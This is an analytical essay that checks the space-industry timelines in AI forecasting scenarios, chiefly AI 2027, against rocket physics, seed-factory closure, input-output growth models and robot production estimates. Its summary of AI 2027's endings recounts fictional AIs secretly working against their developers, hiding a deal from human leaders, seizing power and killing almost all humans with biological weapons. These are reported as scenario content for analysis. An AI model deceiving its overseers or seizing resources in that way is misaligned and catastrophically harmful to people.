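# From robot factories to space industry: testing the timelines in AI scenario endings

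## The steps from factories on Earth to industry in space

Space industry today consists almost entirely of satellites that people build on Earth and launch. Engineers have long studied a more ambitious kind, in which mines and factories beyond Earth use local materials. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard K. O'Neill proposed orbiting colonies of 10,000 people who would build solar power stations and beam the energy to Earth. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), the planetary scientist Philip Metzger argued that robots could set up a complete chain of mining and manufacturing in space within two to four decades. In some recent forecasts of advanced AI, this takes only a few years.

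Events happen in the same order in these forecasts. First, people develop superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It designs and runs a robot economy of factories, mines and power plants worked by AI and robots, which mostly build more of themselves. Governments speed this up by creating special economic zones, where they waive the ordinary rules. Once robots can build the factories that build robots, physical production grows very fast, which forecasters call an industrial explosion. Part of the output goes into rockets, which carry machines to other bodies in space to mine and build. These machines eventually produce a Dyson swarm, a very large number of satellites that orbit the Sun and together capture much of its light.

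AI 2027, a narrative forecast with dates, goes from the first robot factories to rings of satellites around the Sun between 2028 and 2035. Rockets launch in both of its endings, though the AI kills humanity along the way in one and a small committee of people stays in charge in the other. A less detailed scenario on the forum LessWrong, *a 2032 takeoff story*, also puts the industrial explosion before the expansion into space.

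Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that such endings depend on two separate claims. The first is that automating AI research makes AIs far better very quickly. The second is that enough of these AIs can then build things like Dyson swarms within a couple of years. Epoch AI finds the first claim plausible but complains that almost nobody has worked on the second, which depends on how hard these things are to build.

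A scenario's timeline depends largely on the industry's doubling time, the time it takes to double in size, and on whether that time stays constant as the industry grows. If 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, to roughly 100,000 tonnes, and about a millionfold in twenty. Reaching a trillion tonnes, the low end of what AI 2027 puts in orbit round the Sun, would take about 33 doublings. That is 33 years at one doubling a year, or less than three years at one a month.

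### Why reaching orbit is hard

Low Earth orbit, the region from a few hundred to about 2,000 kilometres up where most satellites fly, is close but hard to reach because of the speed required. The International Space Station is about as far from the ground as Houston is from Dallas, as an astronaut aboard it wrote in Smithsonian magazine's *The Tyranny (and Power) of Rocket Travel*. A satellite has to move sideways at nearly 8 kilometres a second to keep falling round the Earth instead of onto it, and the rocket needs another 1.5 to 2 kilometres a second to overcome gravity and air resistance on the climb, for a total of about 9.4. A kilogram in orbit carries about 32 megajoules of energy, seven times as much as a kilogram of TNT.

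A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards, and it has to carry that mass with it. According to the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, the speed gained equals the speed of the exhaust times the natural logarithm of the rocket's full mass divided by its empty mass. Each time the required speed rises by one exhaust speed, the ratio of full to empty mass must be multiplied by 2.7. Chemical engines expel their exhaust at very roughly 3.5 kilometres a second. At that speed, a single-stage rocket bound for orbit must weigh nearly 15 times as much full as empty, so propellant makes up 93% of its full mass, and the tanks, engines and cargo make up the other 7%.

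Engineers ease the problem by stacking stages and dropping each one when its propellant runs out, so that the remaining engines don't have to push dead weight. Even so, the NASA astronaut Don Pettit writes in *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation* that a rocket on the pad is 85 to 90% propellant and less than 2% useful payload. A superintelligence would face the same gravity, but it could lower the price of the hardware and fly it more often.

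Those two things matter more than the fuel bill, because propellant costs far less than the rocket. In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), the research organisation Forethought estimates launch costs for Starship, the large two-stage rocket that SpaceX is developing. It assumes that the vehicle costs $90 million to build and $5 million per flight to operate. If SpaceX threw the rocket away every time, a launch would cost $95 million, or about $475 per kilogram for a 200-tonne load. With full reuse, meaning that SpaceX recovers both stages and flies each ten times, a launch would cost $14 million. The load would fall to 150 tonnes, because the rocket has to save propellant for landing, so the cost would be about $93 per kilogram. The roughly 4,500 tonnes of propellant account for only $0.9 million of the launch cost. For comparison, researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School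 (2026) put the average cost of reaching low Earth orbit in 2025 at $3,868 per kilogram.

### Lifting material from smaller bodies

Under the same equation, a rocket needs far less propellant to leave a small body. Escape velocity is the speed an object needs to leave a body for good, and NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheet* gives it as 11.2 kilometres a second for Earth, 4.3 for Mercury and 2.4 for the Moon. Energy rises with the square of speed, so a kilogram leaving Earth needs about 22 times the energy of one leaving the Moon, and about 7 times that of one leaving Mercury. Reaching a low orbit round the Moon from its surface takes about 1.9 kilometres a second, and the engine in the example above would burn 0.7 tonnes of propellant for every tonne that reached orbit, compared with nearly 14 tonnes from Earth. Asteroids have hardly any gravity, and a speed change of 60 metres a second is enough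 to send material towards Earth from some of those that pass nearby.

Getting equipment there is the expensive part. Metzger estimates that landing one tonne near the Moon's poles requires about four tonnes in low Earth orbit. By Forethought's figures for Starship, launching those four tonnes from Earth burns about 120 tonnes of propellant. A trip to the Moon takes days, but the simplest route to Mercury takes about three and a half months, and the best launch windows for the easiest asteroids to reach can be decades apart. Faster thinking doesn't shorten these waits, though better engines might.

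The Moon and Mercury also have almost no air, so cargo could be launched from them without rocket fuel. A mass driver, an electromagnetic track that accelerates a load and throws it off the surface, could do this, though nobody has yet built one on another world. At an acceleration of 100 times Earth's gravity, which sturdy cargo could survive but people could not, the track would have to be about 3 kilometres long to reach escape velocity on the Moon and about 9 kilometres on Mercury. Launching from the Moon would take only about 0.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram, before losses. According to the news site ChainCatcher, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wants to build AI satellites in lunar factories and launch them this way. The site reports that lunar soil is about 20% silicon and 10% aluminium by weight, the main inputs for solar cells and satellite frames.

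### Seed factories and closure

Since every landed tonne costs so much, designers try to send only a small "seed factory" and build the rest on site. A 1980 NASA summer study chose a mass of 100 tonnes for a seed factory on the Moon. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, reduce the landed mass to between 12 and 41 tonnes, spread over about 20 years, by starting with crude machines that build gradually better ones. For an asteroid, *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes a seed of 8.6 tonnes, launched on a single rocket. Even the 1980 design would fill only about three Starships, based on Forethought's numbers, so launching a seed factory is hardly the obstacle if somebody knows how to build one that works.

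The harder problem is closure, the share of its own parts, by mass, that an off-Earth industry can make without imports from Earth. The 1980 design had 80% closure, so each new 100-tonne factory would still have needed 20 tonnes from Earth. That is manageable for one factory, but ten doublings would take about 20,000 tonnes in total, and the eleventh would take that much again. Imports grow as fast as the industry until the launch rate from Earth limits its growth. Raising closure to 99% cuts imports twentyfold, but they return to their earlier level after little more than four further doublings.

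An early lunar industry would do better to import computer chips than to make them, because chips weigh almost nothing and the machines that make them are heavy and intricate. Metzger and colleagues calculate that within a few decades of exponential growth even the chips would cost too much to launch, and the Moon would need its own chip plants. The factory proposed in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) would make simple parts and still get most of its complicated machinery from Earth. The Moon's geology may also be a limit, since the lunar design in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reaches full closure only with added material from asteroids. Each of that design's 20-tonne factory modules would draw 2 megawatts, about the output of a solar array 100 metres on a side.

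### Data centres and swarms

Orbital data centres might pay for mass launch long before anyone mines the Moon. An orbital data centre is one or more satellites carrying AI chips, powered by sunlight and cooled by radiating heat into space. Forethought estimates that a solar panel in an orbit that follows the line between day and night yields three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. A large data centre project on Earth now reaches a gigawatt or more. In the slower of two build-outs that Forethought sketches, 1,095 Starship launches put up about 4 gigawatts, or about 270 launches per gigawatt.

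The "trillions of tons" of material in AI 2027 would make only the beginnings of a Dyson swarm. If robots turned a trillion tonnes into solar collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre, the collectors would cover a billion square kilometres, about twice the surface of the Earth. At Earth's distance from the Sun, they would catch roughly four billionths of its light, which is still tens of thousands of times the power that humanity uses. A trillion tonnes is about one part in 330 million of the mass of Mercury, the planet that designers of full swarms propose to take apart.

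### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has seen a robot economy, so the evidence for and against these timelines is indirect. Growth models can estimate an upper limit on how fast such an economy could grow. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) takes US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, supposes that robots do all the work, and calculates the fastest rate at which the economy could copy itself. It could double about once a year, or once every 20 months if people consume half the output. This limit applies only to 2017 methods, and Binder expects better methods to raise it. The calculation is also for industry on Earth, with air, water and a working supply chain, and it leaves out political resistance.

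According to Forethought, SpaceX's fastest turnaround of a Falcon rocket is 9 days, while its target for Starship is three flights a day. Only the 9-day turnaround has been demonstrated. But human engineers achieved it under ordinary rules and with ordinary budgets, so it is weak evidence of how often a superintelligence with millions of robots could launch rockets.

Forethought finds that orbital data centres match the cost of those on the ground when launch costs around $100 per kilogram. This gives a target for SpaceX but doesn't predict when, or whether, the company will reach it. The threshold depends on the model's inputs, including a guess that 9% of computing capacity fails each year with nobody there to replace it. Forethought also assumes no transformative AI. Cheap robot labour would lower the cost of both rockets and power plants on the ground, so it is unclear whether orbital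 or ground-based data centres would benefit more.

Design studies can show that a technology is possible without showing when it will arrive. Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space and gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch AI offers this as proof that such work can succeed, but admits that it picked its examples from the successes. Later studies of space industry are no better at predicting dates. Metzger and colleagues call their own assessment "very rough" and leave out the cost of developing the technology, which may well be most of the total. Epoch AI would like engineers to redo such studies with explicit assumptions about how many AIs are at work and how fast they think. The one public example it could name is a solar power system that Binder designed for robots to build, which could double in a matter of weeks. That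 is many times faster than the yearly doubling from his national tables, but it applies to a minimal power system, not a whole economy.

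## What the scenario endings say and when

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest set of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material as a story. The team worked forwards one period at a time, without aiming at a particular ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out how events might unfold, and on comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. They think their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. They also think progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story, and all the events in space come after 2027.

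In September 2027, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, find signs that its best AI is working against them. The story splits in October, after a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain gives up its lead over China to build AIs that its researchers can check.

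### The race ending

By mid-2028 the suspect AI has designed a successor that far surpasses the best humans in every field. The new AI convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments create networks of special economic zones to arm faster, with an AI as central planner. Displaced workers come for the high pay, and the AI directs them through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month.

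In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace their AIs with a single one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves its predecessors' aims. Late that year the zones are overcrowded, so new ones open around the world. Drones from the zones speed up manufacturing "on the critical path to space exploration". By early 2030 the robot economy has filled all the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then finds people too much of an obstacle and kills almost all of them with biological weapons in mid-2030. Its robots spread through the solar system. By 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space and turned it into rings of satellites around the Sun.

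The factories start preparing for space roughly a year before the robots move out among the planets, and the mining and building that follow take less than five years. *AI 2027* does not specify the number of launches, the first destination or the size of the first mine.

### The slowdown ending

In this ending, superintelligence arrives a little later, in April 2028, but the factories start sooner. Both countries announce their zones in February. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts buying car factories. American plants build about a million cars a month, so the authors estimate that converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the story, production is then projected to reach a million a month by mid-year, about six months earlier than in the race ending. That figure includes driverless vehicles and fixed assembly-line equipment as well as humanoid robots.

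In July 2028 China's AI, DeepCent-2, makes a secret offer to Safer-4, OpenBrain's superintelligence. DeepCent-2 doesn't care about China and wants to gather power and computing resources forever, spreading to other stars to get them. Safer-4 wants to fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies. They agree that Safer-4, whose side is stronger, will own most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest, and they use something close to a game-theoretic calculation to set the exact shares. A public peace treaty hides the deal. Safer-4 tells the White House about the deal, but Chinese leaders hear only the cover story. The AIs make this agreement well over a year before the first rocket of the expansion launches.

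The rockets start launching around 2030, after a bloodless coup in China and the creation of an American-led world government. People settle the solar system, terraform it (remake other worlds so that humans can live there) and prepare to go further. The ending gives no tonnages, mentions no satellite rings and doesn't say how long the terraforming takes. In *AI 2027*'s footnotes, the authors expect the world to change much more dramatically "by 2035 or so", but they don't say how. They also list how to divide property in space among the questions people would have to settle collectively, since the secret deal fixes only what each AI gets.

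### Where the calculations stop

The table gives the dated claims from both endings in order, with the reasoning that the authors offer for each.

| Date | Ending | Event | Reasoning given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to May 2028 | Slowdown | The US and China announce special economic zones and get them running | Purchase and conversion of car factories |
| Mid-2028 | Slowdown | Robot production reaches a projected million a month | Output of American car factories |
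| July 2028 | Slowdown | Two AIs divide the resources of space | Relative power of the two sides |
| 2028 | Race | The US and China create special economic zones | Wartime conversion of industry |
| End of 2028 | Race | The zones make a million robots a month | Wartime conversion, about five times faster |
| Late 2029 | Race | More zones open, and manufacturing for space speeds up | None |
| Early 2030 | Race | The robot economy fills the zones and large parts of the ocean | Growth rates of factories, plants and insects |
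| Around 2030 | Slowdown | Rockets launch, and people settle the solar system | None |
| After mid-2030 | Race | Robots spread through the solar system | None |
| By 2035 | Race | Trillions of tons of material form rings round the Sun | Possible sources of material, but no rate |

Nearly all the arithmetic concerns factories. The authors start from the Second World War, when car plants switched to military production, and guess that a million superintelligences could manage such a conversion about five times as fast. They also mention that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They are right to take this with "a massive grain of salt", because a data centre is one site full of equipment that other factories have already made.

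To estimate growth after the conversion, the authors use Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each. If the building weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 600,000 tons, so the factory produces its own weight in cars in about five months. The authors estimate that a robot economy cut off from the human one would double in size in about a year, faster while the two can trade, and possibly much faster later on. The comparison covers only the last step in copying an industry, because a car factory assembles steel, batteries and chips made at other plants. The authors liken the exercise to asking the inventors of the steam engine how quickly a modern car factory could produce its own weight in cars.

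There is nothing comparable to check for launch. The only hint about rocket production is an aside about a possible later economy, in which algae-like machines spread across the oceans and floating factories turn them into large structures, including rockets.

The authors give mining more attention, but only on Earth. They argue that the robot economy wouldn't run out of raw materials, because superintelligences would find new deposits, send robots to strip-mine the seabed and invent better ways of processing ore. They mention space mining only in one footnote, which lists Mercury and the asteroids as sources of material if the AI wants to preserve Earth. The footnote doesn't cover the equipment, energy or travel time.

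That footnote matters because lifting a trillion tonnes from Earth would take nearly seven billion flights at Forethought's 150 tonnes per reusable Starship. The rings are plausible only if most of their material comes from bodies with weaker gravity, and if machines on those bodies double in number several times a year. The authors do not try to show that machines could multiply that fast.

The endings also leave the satellites' purpose unstated. Collecting sunlight is the obvious use, but the data centres in the race ending are on the Earth's surface. Neither ending includes a separate stage in which companies or AIs move computing into orbit.

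### Why the AIs go to space

In the race ending, the AI expands into space for resources. By the end, its goals are roughly to do impressive research, gain knowledge and resources, and preserve and extend its own power. No fixed amount of energy or material would satisfy these goals, and Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

Lack of room plays a smaller part in the move to space than the overcrowded zones suggest. When the robots run out of room in early 2030, they expand onto the prairies and icecaps and then into land that people occupy, presumably because any land on Earth is easier to reach than the Moon. Consensus-1's factories are already preparing for space when it kills humanity to clear the ground.

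Neither motive explains the AI's hurry. According to a footnote about late 2027, the AI would lose only "a tiny sliver of the lightcone" by starting space colonisation a few years later, where the lightcone is the part of the universe it could ever reach. It could lose everything by acting rashly, because people still have nuclear weapons and might stop it for good. It therefore waits until it is almost certain to win. After mid-2030 it has no more reason to wait, but it would still lose almost nothing by taking an extra five or ten years over the satellites. The AI has no deadline in 2035, so the date depends entirely on how fast its machines can multiply and travel.

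Competition would be a better reason to rush, but both endings eliminate it before the rockets launch. *How to Make the Future Better*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names the ability to grab unowned resources in the solar system as one reason space governance could matter. A country or company that expected its rivals to do this would want to get there first. But Consensus-1 has no competitor, and in the slowdown ending the American and Chinese AIs have already agreed on their shares.

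*On Owning Galaxies* criticizes the idea that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence, so that people could trade their OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies, and attributes that idea to a lack of imagination. The objection applies less to the treaty in the slowdown ending than to shares, because the treaty doesn't rely on courts. The two AIs design an AI whose first duty is to enforce the treaty, along with chips that can run only that AI, and both countries install the chips. Shareholders would have no such mechanism and would depend on the AIs, or whoever controls them, to honour their claims.

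### Later scenarios

The group behind these endings, now called the AI Futures Project, published another long scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In it, the American and Chinese governments strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors recommend the deal but don't expect it to happen, though they do intend its later effects as predictions. The ending is therefore a conditional forecast, and comparing its dates with those of the earlier scenario doesn't show that the authors changed their minds by thirteen years.

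The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has a supplement on space governance on its website, under "Speculative Analysis". According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical post on LessWrong, Alexander said the team moved its material on space out of the main text partly because it worried how readers in Washington would react. The move is therefore no sign that the team has come to doubt the expansion into space.

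According to the same critic, people in the scenario's epilogue receive sellable claims to resources in space, and some buy up other people's galaxies. The supplement discusses handing out a tenth of the resources at once, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium, as well as making people wait before they may sell. The critic objects that sellable claims would end up with the rich, as shares in Russian state companies did after the Soviet Union collapsed, and would prefer claims that nobody can sell. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a commenter doubts that most people could find a buyer at all, because if everyone on Earth received about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money in the world to buy out more than a small minority.

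How ownership is settled could affect when people launch. The critic notes that the supplement raises one of the same worries as the post, that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the years of fastest AI progress competing for position. Splitting the allocation over centuries would weaken the incentive to launch early, provided everyone trusted the arrangement. But neither the post nor the forum discussion addresses how soon anyone could physically reach the resources.

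The main events of the 2032 takeoff story on LessWrong start about five years later than those of the race ending. In 2032 the story splits into a fast branch, in which researchers discover brain-like algorithms, and a slow branch, in which AIs gradually learn to keep learning on the job. Its order of events matches that of the AI Futures Project, but the agreement is weak evidence. The author wrote the story over three Sundays, partly to encourage others to try the exercise, and calls its endings "particularly open ended and weak".

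### The authors' revised dates

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. Their medians, the dates by which each of them thought AGI as likely as not, were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035. So some of them saw an even chance that AGI would not arrive before the year in which satellites ring the Sun in their story.

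In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace the story predicted, on the measures they could quantify. At that rate, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the story fits into 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would delay the transition further unless AI's own help with research made up for it. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic would put superintelligence around the end of 2028.

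Their forecasts for a milestone on the way to superintelligence have also moved earlier during 2026. The milestone is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AIs were completing longer coding tasks sooner than expected. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the forecasts had moved slightly earlier again by August, and say they had found a method they liked better, which tracks how much AI speeds up software engineers' work at the leading companies.

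How far this shifts the dates in space depends on assumptions about the later steps. If superintelligence comes in 2030, as the AI Futures Project expects without a deal, and everything after it takes as long as in the race ending, the rings of satellites would be in place by about 2037 or 2038. If all the events in the scenario instead unfolded at 65% of their original pace, counting from its publication in April 2025, the rings would be in place around 2040. There is no particular reason to expect mines and rockets to lag by the same proportion as AI research, and measurements of how well AIs write code can't show whether they will.

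## How fast a robot economy could turn to building for space

Before robots can mine other worlds, the economy on Earth has to grow large enough to equip them. Of the steps in the scenario endings, this is the easiest to study, because factories that make machines already exist and governments publish detailed accounts of their inputs.

### How fast machines can make more machines

Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what industries buy from each other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could switch to making arms. An entry for aluminium smelting might show how much electricity, ore and machining goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry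 owns.

Binder then replaces the workers with robots and computing, so each industry pays for these instead of wages. A $30,000 robot that works round the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would slow growth only slightly, because they are a small part of what the economy has to produce.

The last step is to find the mix of industries that could grow fastest if they all grew at the same rate and put everything they made into further growth. John von Neumann worked out the mathematics in the 1930s. Let x list the yearly output of every industry. For each unit of output, A gives the materials it uses up, D the equipment it wears out and K the equipment it ties up. An economy growing at a rate g has to cover all of this from its own production:

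x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Only one mix of industries solves the equation without any negative outputs, and its g is the maximum growth rate. If there were only one kind of machine, and each made enough in a year to cover its own materials and repairs plus 70% of another machine, g would be 0.7 and the number of machines would double in about a year.

Binder's calculation gives a similar figure for American industry. Allowing for poorer ores and construction time, the doubling time is about 14 months if factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and nine months if they never stop. The present economy takes decades to double mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. There is also little point in building more factories than people can staff. Raw materials hardly affect the result, since mining is only about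 1% of output. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time toward two years.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reaches a similar starting speed with a shorter argument. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their physical capital each year, which suggests that the capital could copy itself in two years. Round-the-clock work and better management might cut that to one. The paper also estimates that a $100,000 humanoid robot doing the work of six labourers would earn back its cost in five months. However, the $100,000 assumes rented space in existing factories, and having to build new ones raises the estimate to a year or more. The main text settles on roughly a year, while an appendix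 concludes with "a few years".

These estimates agree partly because they have a common origin. Binder was one of two people who suggested the capital calculation to Davidson and Hadshar, and the yearly doubling in *AI 2027* is also based on a present-day factory. Together, the estimates suggest that existing methods, without human workers, would allow a doubling in roughly one to two years, but they don't support a doubling in one to two months.

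### The slow start

An economy growing at its maximum rate would consist mostly of machinery, metals, energy and construction, unlike today's. Binder models the change with a simplified table of 71 industries. In the model, investors outbid everyone else for machine tools and builders, and the prices of physical goods rise at first. Machinery and metal production can double within months because so little of today's output goes into growth. Electricity production grows more slowly because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand. It doubles after about four years and again after another two. Stripping existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, since most of them are homes or still in use.

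In *AI 2027*'s race ending, the special economic zones start up in 2028 and the robot economy fills large parts of the ocean by early 2030. On Binder's schedule, the electricity supply would not have doubled by then. The robot economy in this ending would therefore need methods far better than those of 2017 almost from the start.

Robot production is another test of the early dates. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Epoch AI's Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They put little weight on that trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Factories made about 570,000 industrial robot arms in the same year, and at recent growth rates, annual output takes eight years to double.

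A surge in demand would speed this up, but only after a delay. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months, so OpenBrain's purchase of car factories in the slowdown ending is a sensible way to save time. Land and labour are not serious obstacles, since ten million humanoids a year would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and some 40,000 people to build them.

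Gears are the scarcest component. Electric motors spin fast with little force, so a robot's joints need high-precision gears, called reducers, to make the movement slower and stronger. Planetary reducers suit load-bearing joints. The world makes about 3 million of them a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so robot makers could build 500,000 humanoids a year if they bought every one. Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise the supply of reducers 10 to 30 times by 2030, because making them doesn't require clean rooms or chipmaking tolerances. If the demand arrived at the end of 2027, they would consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, and more than 15 million possible only with unusual luck.

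*AI 2027* predicts a million robots a month in 2028, at least two years sooner than Denain and Rivière do. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the scenario's count for the slowdown ending includes vehicles and fixed equipment, and Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion without robots to help them. A superintelligence might also design robots that need fewer precise gears. But it would still have to wait for the first factories, so a million a month by the middle of 2028, a few months after the zones open, looks too early. A date a year or two later would be easier to defend.

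Production figures also leave out how long a robot lasts. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AIs could maintain and expand their own industry if every person died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives a median estimate of 50 years. He worries mainly about repair, because a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth having, however many the factory can make. He also expects that some awkward jobs, such as those in crawl spaces or at a remote mine in Chile, would still need people close by.

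Binder has a good answer to the second worry, at least on Earth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers displaced by robots from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. The Moon would have no displaced workers. A robot economy could therefore grow quickly on Earth for years before its machines were reliable enough to work unattended on another world.

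### How much faster better methods could make it

The estimate of yearly doubling is based on production methods designed for human workers. Robots don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. In an economy that doubles every year, building a machine to last 30 years also wastes material, because the machine is a negligible part of the economy for almost all of its working life. And since robot labour is cheap, it would make economic sense to bring back some methods from as early as 1947 that used more workers and less machinery per tonne of steel. With these kinds of changes and no new technology, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

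Below that, construction time starts to become the main limit on growth. Suppose machines would multiply at a rate a if new ones started work at once, but each takes a time T to build and install. The machines that start work today were begun a time T ago, when the economy was smaller, so the growth rate g falls to the solution of g = a × e^(−gT). Machines that could otherwise double every three months will double only every six if construction takes six months. Making them twice as productive shortens the doubling time to about four months, rather than halving it.

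The minimal solar power system that he designed for robots to build shows what might be possible with decades of engineering progress. Its panels are thin plastic films that robots roll out over the ground and replace after a year. The system, including the factories that make it, could double every ten days to a month. But energy is a relatively simple product, while robots, vehicles and chips need much longer supply chains, and he accepts that these could be the real limit.

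Forethought expects growth to accelerate through three stages. First, AI directs human workers through phones and cameras, which might raise physical output about tenfold as workers and firms become nearly as productive as the best ones and office staff move into manual jobs. Second, robot factories take over when people can't work any more efficiently. Third, nanotechnology produces tiny machines that build almost anything and multiply within days or weeks. That speed has precedents in biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

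During the robot stage, growth speeds up because things get cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience. Forethought uses past learning curves, which relate cost to the amount produced, to estimate that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The timeline depends heavily on that number. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. Going from 100 tonnes of machinery to a trillion tonnes takes 33 doublings, which would then need only about six years, even if no doubling took less than a week.

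That is the best theoretical case for satellite rings by the mid-2030s, but it relies on a doubtful use of learning curves. Those curves track what a product costs, including wages. Over the past 70 years, American manufacturers cut costs largely by replacing workers with machinery, while Binder estimates that the maximum rate at which their equipment could reproduce itself fell by more than half. Engineers who set out to make machinery copy itself quickly would surely do better than engineers who never tried, but no past curve measures how much better.

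### What the growth buys for space

Rockets, propellant plants and launch sites are ordinary industrial products, and the 2017 tables include an entry for makers of missiles and spacecraft. As long as the launch industry is small, it can grow much faster than the rest of the economy by taking steel, machine tools and robots from other industries, without waiting for the electricity supply to double.

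At a large enough scale, energy does limit launches, because propellant is mostly a way of storing energy. Starship burns methane, the main component of natural gas, with liquid oxygen. On Forethought's figures for the reusable version, a million flights a year would lift 150 million tonnes and burn roughly a billion tonnes of methane, about a third of current world production of natural gas. After a few doublings, the economy on Earth could support very large fleets of satellites and send plenty of equipment to the Moon, but it could not support the billions of flights needed to lift the rings' material from Earth.

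Growth models also favor launching late. A machine tool sent to the Moon no longer makes machine tools on Earth, so it counts as consumption in Binder's equation. According to the turnpike theorem in economics, a planner with a distant goal should first grow the economy in whatever mix grows fastest, then switch to the desired product near the end. If output doubles every year, waiting one more year and then sending the same share delivers twice as much. *AI 2027*'s race ending roughly follows this rule, since its robots cover much of the Earth before they spread through the solar system. But the rule leaves out what people could learn from a few early missions, which would be especially useful if machines are likely to fail in unfamiliar ways on the Moon.

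Binder's method can't be used to estimate how fast industry would grow once it reached space, because each column of an input-output table lists the purchases of an existing industry. Nobody has run a smelter on the Moon, so there is no record of how much power it would use, how often its parts would wear out in the dust or which supplies would have to come from Earth. Engineers can estimate those numbers, but their estimates would be less reliable than a government survey of working factories. The yearly doubling on Earth isn't even a rough guide. Growth on the Moon could be faster, because machinery might be simpler and sunlight stronger, or slower, because any missing spare part would have to come by rocket.

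### Whether more researchers could make up the time

Binder expects AI minds to far outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and their inventions would change production again. Cotra goes much further in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, expecting a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent things radically faster than people could, including better versions of themselves. "A year or two into this process", they would probably have "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". If she is right, growth rates based on today's factories hardly matter.

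Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a more moderate argument, that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a technology that human engineers would need 30 years to develop would take three. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the AIs were capable enough, because the companies are already automating as much of their own work as they can. That is persuasive for AI companies and chip designers, but mining firms and launch sites are much less used to automating their work. Cotra does expect AI companies to buy their way into the slower parts of their supply chain.

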